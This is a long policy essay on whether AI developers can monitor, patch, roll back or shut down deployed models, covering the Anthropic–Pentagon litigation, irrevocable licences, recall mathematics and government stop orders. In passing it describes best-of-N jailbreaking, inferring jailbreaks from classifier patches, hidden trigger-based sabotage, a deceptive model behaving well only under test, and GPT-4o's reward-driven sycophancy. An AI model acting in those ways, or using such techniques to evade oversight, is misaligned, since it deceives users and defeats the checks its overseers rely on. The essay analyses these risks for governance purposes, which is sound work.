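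The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation but told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Meanwhile, the military kept using the model, mainly through a Palantir system called Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

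### Control over a running copy and over the next version

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

Anthropic had already told the appeals court that it has no kill switch, and it explained why in sworn evidence in California. It hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model, which does not change with use, and it cannot see what the military asks. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

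Anthropic cannot push out an update either. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud companies and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations before anyone approves the new model for operational use. Their testers send it prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

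The government did not rebut any of this. By August, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case rested on distrust of Anthropic. In a court filing, it argued that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". At an earlier hearing, a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, had said that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the military was doing.

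A developer can thus have a great deal of power over the next version even if it has none over a running copy. It decides what the next version will refuse, how well it performs and whether the customer gets it at all. The customer can protect itself from visible changes. If a new Claude refuses more military requests, the testers will probably notice, and the Pentagon can keep the old one.

A hidden change is harder to catch. Suppose that a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, and that the testers try 10,000 requests of the same kind. The chance that they see no misbehaviour at all is

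(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

A department that sends the model a million requests a day would then see about ten failures a day. A developer that wanted to sabotage the model could make the behaviour even harder to detect by tying it to a rare phrase or situation that no tester would think to try. The Pentagon's fear is therefore technically sound, but it applies to every developer whose models the military uses, so excluding one developer does little to reduce the risk.

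Control over future versions is also a poor substitute for remote shutdown. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in Claude Gov, it would have to train a replacement, wait for others to test it and persuade the Pentagon to install it. The 180-day removal period suggests how slowly a customer may act even when it distrusts a model. An emergency stop would surely be quicker than that planned replacement, but staff whose work depends on a model will still hesitate to turn it off.

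### The appeals court's ruling

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One of them, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), ruled on 25 September 2026. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

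The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding such a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

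Anthropic lost even though it had no kill switch, because the majority was concerned with what the company puts into a model before delivery. Both judges in the majority had hinted at this concern at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

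Anthropic had argued that the statute covers only hostile actors. The majority disagreed and gave the statute's verbs their plain dictionary meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. "Manipulate" means to arrange or control something skilfully, and "deny" means to decline to grant something. The majority focused on what Anthropic does to Claude, regardless of its reasons.

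Henderson read the same words, along with the law's legislative history, as covering "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

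The statute's wording partly supports each side. "Any person" and "otherwise manipulate" are broad, but the verbs beside them mostly describe hostile acts. Henderson has the stronger argument about consequences, because Anthropic had stated its limits openly and the Pentagon had worked under them for two years.

If the ruling stands, it will make some safety measures harder to sell to the US military. The majority counted restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as evidence of risk, and such training is one of the few safeguards that still work on a machine with no outside connection. The same reasoning would seem to cover a chip that its maker designed to stop working when its licence expires. The Pentagon could exclude suppliers of such products, though it does not have to.

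### The California ruling and the appeals

A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the other designation. That designation rested on an older, more narrowly worded statute, which refers to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The courts disagreed partly because the statutes were worded differently and partly because they interpreted the same events differently.

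Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which it received a Top Secret clearance and consistent praise. Nobody in government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the negotiations reached the press. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Amodei had campaigned for limits on AI throughout the same two years without suffering for it. In its view, the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term, and that is not retaliation for speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this reasoning at length. Henderson did not reach the question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

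The two incidents behind the majority's reasoning look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

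The government's own conduct also makes it hard to believe that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". Within weeks, agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's next model, Mythos. Officials who expected the company to sabotage its software would be unlikely to seek more of it. The Pentagon may still have had a milder, reasonable worry that Claude would refuse a task at a bad moment, and the D.C. Circuit found that worry sufficient.

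*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that Lin's judgment set aside the designation before her but not the other one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. The government had appealed against Lin's March preliminary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

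On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argues the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts makes a rehearing more plausible.

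### What an irrevocable licence would prevent

The Pentagon wanted to control what it could use a model for. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, went further in a March 2026 draft contract clause. The draft would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose for the length of the contract. A revised draft in June narrowed the licence. A draft doesn't bind suppliers until its wording appears in a signed contract, but the March version is useful for examining what a buyer can achieve through legal irrevocability alone.

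Under an irrevocable licence, a supplier that dislikes what an agency is doing cannot cancel the agency's permission to use the model. But a hosted model works only while the supplier's servers answer requests, and permission to use the model does not keep the servers running. The table shows how the March wording would apply to the main ways an agency might lose a hosted model.

| What happens | Effect of an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract |
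|---|---|
| The supplier objects to a lawful use and ends the service | Puts the supplier in breach, though it can still do it |
| The supplier recalls a version it considers dangerous | The same, unless the contract makes an exception |
| The model refuses a lawful request because of its training | None, unless the contract also covers refusals |
| The supplier retires the version the agency uses | None, unless the contract guarantees that version |
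| Another part of the government orders a shutdown | Probably none |
| The contract ends | None |

Federal agencies lost access to Anthropic models twice in 2026, both times because of government orders. After Trump's order in February, the GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies. The Treasury, the State Department and others dropped Claude within days, although Anthropic had offered to keep serving the government. In June, the Commerce Department's order ended everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

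An irrevocable licence from Anthropic would not have helped agencies in February, but it might have helped a little in June, when Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationalities in time. An agency could have argued that the licence required Anthropic to provide a separate connection for staff whose citizenship the agency had already verified. But the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some agencies after two weeks, so the outage might well have ended before the dispute was settled.

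An irrevocable licence would give more protection to an agency that runs the model on its own systems. Anthropic already has no technical means of stopping Claude there, and the licence would also prevent it from asking a court to stop a lawful use. When the contract ended, the agency would lose the right to run its copy, but the supplier could not check whether it had stopped unless the contract provided for inspections.

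These contracts would harm safety most when the case for recalling a hosted model is borderline. A developer with clear proof that a model was helping people build weapons would presumably shut it down and accept the legal costs. When the evidence is incomplete, a possible legal claim from the US government gives the developer a reason to wait, often in the cases where an early shutdown would prevent the most harm. An exception for serious defects would remove most of the problem with little disadvantage to agencies, provided the contract defined a defect narrowly enough to exclude disagreements about policy.

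### Who should decide on lawful use

The D.C. Circuit majority gave the democratic argument briefly, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026) adds, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that commanders cannot be sure what a critical AI system will do when its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business.

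This argument is very strong against a supplier that wants a say in particular operations. Michael alleged that Anthropic's leaders proposed this in December 2025, with the Pentagon phoning the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the proposal was bad, because an employee with no military responsibility and little knowledge of the situation could have decided whether an attack went ahead.

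The argument is weaker against limits that both sides agree on before anyone relies on the model. Amodei also accepts that the government makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude makes mistakes that could kill people, which its developer is well placed to judge. An engine maker can similarly refuse to certify its engine for a certain altitude without making military decisions. His objection to surveillance is more political, since it rests on the view that a practice can be lawful only because legislators have not caught up with the technology. Many people would rather leave that judgement to Congress or the courts than to a company.

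The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic's refusal deprived it of one product but did not stop it from pursuing either use. A government that can buy from other suppliers keeps its authority over lawful use without forcing any company to sell. If only one company could supply a capability that the country badly needed, or if all the leading developers imposed the same limits, private companies would in effect be setting military policy. The case for compelling them through a public legal process would then be much stronger.

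On balance, governments should decide how to use what they buy, and developers should be free to refuse a sale or to state in advance what their models cannot safely do. This does not settle what should happen when a model turns out to be faulty. A contract could let the government decide on every lawful use and still let the developer halt a version that had started to ignore its operators' instructions. On the Pentagon's classified systems, such a right would be of little use at present, because Anthropic would have to learn of the fault from the Pentagon and then ask the Pentagon to turn the model off.

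## Developer safety plans that depend on remote access

Anthropic cannot monitor its model or turn it off on the Pentagon's classified systems. Its safety plans for most other customers depend on being able to do both, and OpenAI's plans depend on much the same abilities. Both companies knowingly release models with gaps in their safeguards and count on finding and closing those gaps while people are using the models.

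### The 2023 framework for correcting a released model

In 2023, there was little public work on what a developer should do if a model proved dangerous after release. O'Brien and colleagues tried to fill that gap with *Deployment corrections*, which gave two reasons why testing before release is not enough. Tests miss some dangers, because a harmful use may appear only when the model interacts with other systems, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A model can also become more capable after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

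They grouped the possible responses into five kinds: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, reducing what it can do (for instance by filtering its outputs or shortening the text it can take into account at once), forbidding high-stakes uses, and, in the worst case, shutting the model down. They expected developers to combine these measures according to the danger, and to trigger some automatically where a failure might spread faster than people could react.

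The four stages of the response are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. In one invented case, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and users discover they can now run AI agents without interruption. Journalists then find that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company has already prepared a plan for this kind of misuse and a list of customers, such as emergency services, that must keep their access. Its security team sees the press reports and analyses the company's own data. The company restores the old limit for everyone who is not on the list, then raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding new restrictions.

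If the customers ran this model on their own machines, only the preparation could go ahead as planned. The company could still read the newspapers, but it would have no usage data and could not enforce its new hourly limit. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advised developers to keep control over access, to take care when partners hold the weights, and to include the right to restrict a model in their contracts.

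They also expected developers to hesitate to shut a model down, because doing so can break customers' products, cause deaths in some industries, and send customers to a less careful competitor. These harms grow as more people come to depend on a model, so developers may find the most important models hardest to shut down.

### What developers now promise after release

Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) found in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that these commitments could be considerably improved on monitoring and incident response after release. Developers have since written much more about both.

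OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, provides for classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations after launch. OpenAI also has a written plan for AI safety incidents and teams to contain them. It treats the abilities it finds in tests as a minimum, since users may later get more out of the model. For manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A customer who runs a model on an isolated machine would remove that monitoring, which is the main protection against this risk.

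OpenAI says it considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards, and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. Applied consistently, this would mean reassessing a model before giving it to an air-gapped customer, and a model that passed the first assessment could fail the second. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. No longer being able to see how customers use the model would seem to be one of them. Google faces a similar problem because it sells Gemini both as a hosted service and for disconnected machines.

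By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This monitoring was complete only for internal uses in which a model had access to tools.

Anthropic has explained its reasoning most fully for Fable 5. The model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks have four layers: controls on who gets access, training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive, and later analysis of stored records. Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic therefore aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch them before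 anyone uses them at scale.

A simple calculation shows how much of this strategy depends on monitoring. Suppose that an attacker sends many variations of a forbidden request, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards. Without monitoring, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 5,000. Now suppose that the developer notices each attempt with a probability of only 1 in 100, but bans the attacker as soon as it does. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is

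0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01 − 0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

In this example, a monitor that catches only 1 attempt in 100 still reduces the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to 9 per cent. On an isolated, unmonitored machine, the attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. A safeguard that is adequate for a hosted model may therefore be inadequate for the same model on a customer's premises.

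Ee and colleagues illustrate the need for several layers of protection with an accident in 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the break-up and the fall defeated three of them, and only the last one held. Layers are worth much less if a single event can disable several at once. Cutting an AI model's connection to its developer disables log analysis, bans and quick patches together, because they all depend on that connection.

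### Four plans under five kinds of deployment

The table shows who can carry out each of four common plans. Unless otherwise noted, the entries are for a customer who has agreed only to an ordinary supply contract.

| Deployment | Detecting misuse from logs | Banning a user | Patching a safeguard | Rolling back a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer | The developer, at once | The developer, for all customers together | The developer, within about a day |
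| Run in a cloud partner's regional data centre | The partner; the developer if the contract allows it | The partner or the developer | The partner, once it has the new safeguard | The partner, once it has the older version |
| On-premises with encrypted weights | The customer; the developer only through a connection or shared logs | The customer; the supplier can at most refuse keys to the whole customer | The customer, when it installs the update | The customer; the supplier can press it by withholding keys for the faulty version |
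| Air-gapped | The customer | The customer | The customer, from a drive | The customer, if it has the older version |
| Open-weight, on the user's own machines | Each operator | Each operator, for its own service | Each operator, if it wants to | Each operator, if it wants to |

### Detecting misuse from logs

The step that needs remote access is comparing many requests from different times and accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier may struggle to detect the attack from a single variation, but it is easy to recognise when hundreds are examined together. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many ordinary-looking requests.

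Anthropic's 30-day retention also applies when customers use its most capable models through another company's cloud. Automated systems look for patterns in the stored data. By default, no employee can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so if, for example, the systems flag something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they look. When customers use Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's equivalent, the stored data stays with Amazon or Google, so the developer doesn't always hold the records, even for a hosted model.

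Many customers in regulated industries found the policy hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic designed after consulting more than 100 of them. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse the records over a rolling period for stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to review anything.

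This arrangement should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's password or an employee who abuses the bank's account, because the bank wants to catch both. It is much weaker if the bank's management is behind the misuse, since the warning then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic could still cut the bank off, because it hosts the model, but it might not learn of the misuse.

Anthropic planned to phase in the new system from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for internal business applications with no retention. For those customers, Anthropic has given up much of the protection that it presented in June as essential to releasing the model safely. They are probably low-risk, since they are mostly large companies with their own security teams. But Anthropic says stolen credentials are among the threats that are difficult to detect without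 monitoring, and the exemption would also cover a thief who got into one of these accounts.

An on-premises customer could in principle run the same analysis, but most would see only their own traffic and would miss an attack divided among several organisations. The developer of a hosted model can compare traffic across all its customers.

### Banning accounts

A ban works because the user must send each new request to the developer's servers. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the company's rules or circumvent its safeguards may lose access. In August 2026, OpenAI removed a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The accounts were promoting a supposed expert community based in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI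 discovered the larger operation while investigating some AI-generated social media posts.

The bans took away the operators' accounts, but not their website or their ability to use another company's model. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so the case is better evidence of how a developer traces linked accounts than of how much harm a ban prevents.

How well bans work also depends on how easily a banned user can return. In the earlier calculation, an attacker with one account had a 9 per cent chance of success. An attacker who could open ten accounts, one after another, would have about a 61 per cent chance (1 − 0.91^10 ≈ 0.61). Identity checks that keep banned users from opening new accounts therefore matter nearly as much as detection.

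When a model runs on a customer's premises, the developer usually knows the customer but not the individuals who use the model. O'Brien and colleagues noted a similar difficulty with people who reach a hosted model through another company's product, and suggested identity checks and data-sharing rules. If a ministry runs an encrypted model for 20,000 officials and one of them misuses it, the supplier's only remote measure is to refuse new keys to the whole ministry. Few suppliers would do that because of one official, and the ministry would have good reason to object. If the deployment is air-gapped and its keys are permanent, the supplier has no remote measure at all. In either case, the ministry can still dismiss the official and would likely want to.

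### Patching a safeguard after a jailbreak

To patch a safeguard, a developer has to learn of a jailbreak, reproduce it, judge its severity, prepare a fix and put the fix between users and the model. The last step needs remote access, which lets one change protect every hosted customer, including those unaware of the problem.

After the June order that took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic said it would keep a team available around the clock to watch for reports of jailbreaks, and invited outside researchers to submit them. It promised to begin deploying preliminary measures for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It has also drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how much effort they take to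 use, and how easily others can find them.

The June shutdown shows why developers need to be able to stop a model as well as patch it. Fable 5 was unavailable while Anthropic trained the new classifier, so nobody could use the reported technique on it. Anthropic regards the technique as minor, so blocking it during that time probably made little difference. A universal jailbreak would be most dangerous in the weeks before a patch was ready, and a developer would want to restrict or withdraw the model until then. Anthropic's draft allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix.

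On-premises customers would have to install a new safety classifier themselves, and some may decide that the added safety isn't worth having more harmless requests blocked. Hosted customers would have more harmless requests blocked too, but the developer can make the change without asking them.

Distributing a patch can also help attackers. Anthropic points out that people sometimes work out how to exploit a software flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. Similarly, an attacker with the old and new versions of a classifier could compare what they block, infer the jailbreak, and use it on machines whose owners had not yet updated. When the classifier stays on the developer's servers, an attacker can only test it from outside, and after an update the old version is no longer in use anywhere.

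### Rolling back a faulty version

The best-documented rollback is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The model was then the basis of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health.

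The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and that no test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It now thinks several changes that had each seemed beneficial combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users often prefer answers that agree with them.

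The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

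OpenAI relied on remote access both to detect the problem and to roll back the model. It noticed the problem through user feedback, and it could redirect requests to the older weights without asking anyone to install anything. If 500 million people had depended on thousands of separately managed copies, many of those people would have kept using the sycophantic version for weeks.

But a customer who manages its own copy might never have installed the update. The Pentagon's testers, who compare each new Claude with earlier versions, could well have still been examining the update when OpenAI withdrew it. Slow updating protects customers from faults that appear within days, but not from faults that take months to appear, because by then they have approved the faulty version and built their work around it. They may also have deleted the older version or found security problems in it.

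### How quickly a recall takes effect

Suppose that a developer recalls a model with a dangerous fault. In this illustration, 70 per cent of copies run in hosted deployments and stop at once. Customers manage another 20 per cent and replace them gradually, so that half of those still running disappear every 30 days. Nobody ever replaces the remaining 10 per cent. After *t* days, the share of copies still running is

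0.2 × 2^(−t/30) + 0.1.

The share of copies not yet updated is 30 per cent immediately after the recall, 20 per cent after 30 days and 12.5 per cent after 90, and it never falls below 10 per cent. Persuading customers to update twice as fast would lower the day-90 figure only to 10.3 per cent. Persuading half of the owners who would never update to join the slow updaters would lower it to 8.1 per cent. After the first few weeks, the share depends more on how many copies are never updated than on how quickly the others are.

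The share of copies is a poor measure of risk, however, because people who want to misuse a model can choose which copy to use. Suppose these people are at first spread across the copies in the same proportions as everyone else, and half of those who lose access through the recall immediately move to a copy that nobody updates.

| Days after the recall | Copies still running | Dangerous users still active |
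|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% |
| 30 | 20% | 60% |
| 90 | 12.5% | 56% |
| 180 | 10.3% | 55% |

By day 90, the recall has removed seven-eighths of the copies but stopped fewer than half of the dangerous users. The result could be even worse, because someone planning a serious crime would prefer a copy without logs from the beginning. If 80 per cent of dangerous users had already chosen one, the recall could stop at most 20 per cent of them.

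Whether dangerous users can move to the remaining copies depends on what kind of copies they are. If the weights are on the internet, anyone with suitable hardware can use them. An encrypted model on a ministry's isolated server is of little use to an outside criminal, so the danger would come mainly from the ministry itself or from a thief. Ten per cent of copies is a much smaller problem if they are in well-guarded government buildings than if they are downloadable files.

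For faults that harm ordinary users, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, the number of people still using the faulty version is a reasonable measure of the harm, since few of them are looking for the fault. One copy may serve a dozen people or several million, so a developer should count users rather than copies. It should also give more weight to critical work, because armed forces and public services are among the organisations most likely to insist on an irrevocable deployment, and an unreliable model can do more harm there than in an office that uses it to draft letters.

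### Stopping a model inside the developer's own systems

Irrevocable deployments don't affect a developer's ability to shut down models on its own machines. Developers run their newest models there for training, testing and research, often months before any customer receives them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the company's research jobs in which a model produces output. The system can stop any of these jobs, and it halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

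OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room itself goes down, model output stops by default, much as a chip stops when its permission expires. A developer can accept an occasional unnecessary stop, because interrupting an experiment wastes time and money but does not cut off a hospital's access to AI.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automated system triggers a stop. Control Room works with monitoring that looks for misbehaving models, and a fast stop doesn't help if that monitoring misses something. Control Room can also stop only the jobs it tracks. In July 2026, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, showed OpenAI that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

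These internal halts protect against a model that turns against its developer during training or research, which is one of the most serious dangers in many safety plans. The demand for irrevocable AI does not weaken them. But they offer no protection once a customer has its own copy, and a fault that the developer discovers the following year may already be in hundreds of copies elsewhere.

### Whether open-weight models have already made recall pointless

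Sceptics can reply that the ability to shut models down remotely, which developers are defending, has already lost most of its value. If criminals can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, withdrawing a hosted model only inconveniences honest customers, and a few deployments that the developer can't switch off make little difference.

The June case supports them. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the models that matched Fable 5's findings in Anthropic's tests, so recalling Fable 5 could hardly keep that knowledge from anyone. The leading hosted models also refuse some security tasks that Mistral's Large 4 will carry out, so an attacker who cannot get past their safeguards may be better off with Large 4, even though it is weaker.

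Anthropic's severity scale follows the same logic. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, however clever it is. The company uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

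The value of a recall therefore depends on how far the hosted model is ahead of the models people can download. At the end of October 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models scored little more than half as much as the leading hosted models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The index is only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities, because it does not directly measure the ability to attack computers or design weapons. But in June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards, could have given attackers abilities that no open-weight model offered.

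Recalling a hosted model keeps its dangerous abilities out of reach only until open-weight models match them. If that happens nine months after the hosted model's release, a recall in the third month delays access by six months at most, and a recall in the tenth month does nothing to stop anyone who can run the open model. A six-month delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that attackers would have exploited. The delay may also last longer for criminals who cannot afford the hardware to run a very large model, though some of them will be able to rent it.

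Open-weight models can make it more important for developers to be able to withdraw hosted ones. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, the weights of a capable model leak, and people use it to devise attacks on the filters of a stronger hosted model. The hosted model starts giving out dangerous information, including a way to make airborne rabies. Its developer considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but the leaked model is good enough at hacking to break into their accounts, so the developer withdraws the stronger model from everyone. The developer could not have withdrawn it if customers had held their own copies.

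The sceptics' argument also applies only to misuse. The existence of other models doesn't help people who depend on a faulty one. GPT-4o's users needed the rollback whatever else they could download, and the same would be true for users of a model that had started to ignore its operators' instructions.

On misuse, the sceptics are right about older models but wrong about the newest ones. A copy that the developer can't switch off adds little to the danger from criminals if anyone can already download a model at least as capable. But when a model is as far ahead of open-weight models as the leading ones were in October, such a copy removes a protection that still works, at least until open-weight models catch up.

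## Government stop orders and coordinated pauses

If a developer hesitates to withdraw a dangerous model, a government can order the developer or the cloud company hosting the model to shut it down. The order works only if the company receiving it is within the government's jurisdiction and can still stop the model.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

The US Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. New rules normally go through public consultation, but the department can avoid this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control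 sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The June letter, which Bloomberg published four days after Anthropic received it, required a licence before foreign nationals could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off, although the letter did not formally order a shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, describes the letter as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The guide also advises customers to check their own software, because an American company might breach the controls if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's question to Fable 5.

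Lawyers disagree about whether the government had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by customers in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter, however, covered foreigners of every nationality and did not specify a military-intelligence use. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

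Neither provision establishes that using a hosted model is an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends prompts and receives answers without ever seeing the weights or source code. In 2016, the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

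The government's best reply is that access arguably does give away the technology through distillation, which means training a new model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay counters by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a release of the source code.

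Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another legal route, in which some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, may themselves count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

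Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The doubts seem better founded, because in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology under export law. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered that use.

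These doubts did little to help customers in June. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and a week later the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. A government can therefore stop a hosted model for weeks on a doubtful legal basis, because the developer complies without waiting for a court ruling, which may never come.

### When the weights are already abroad

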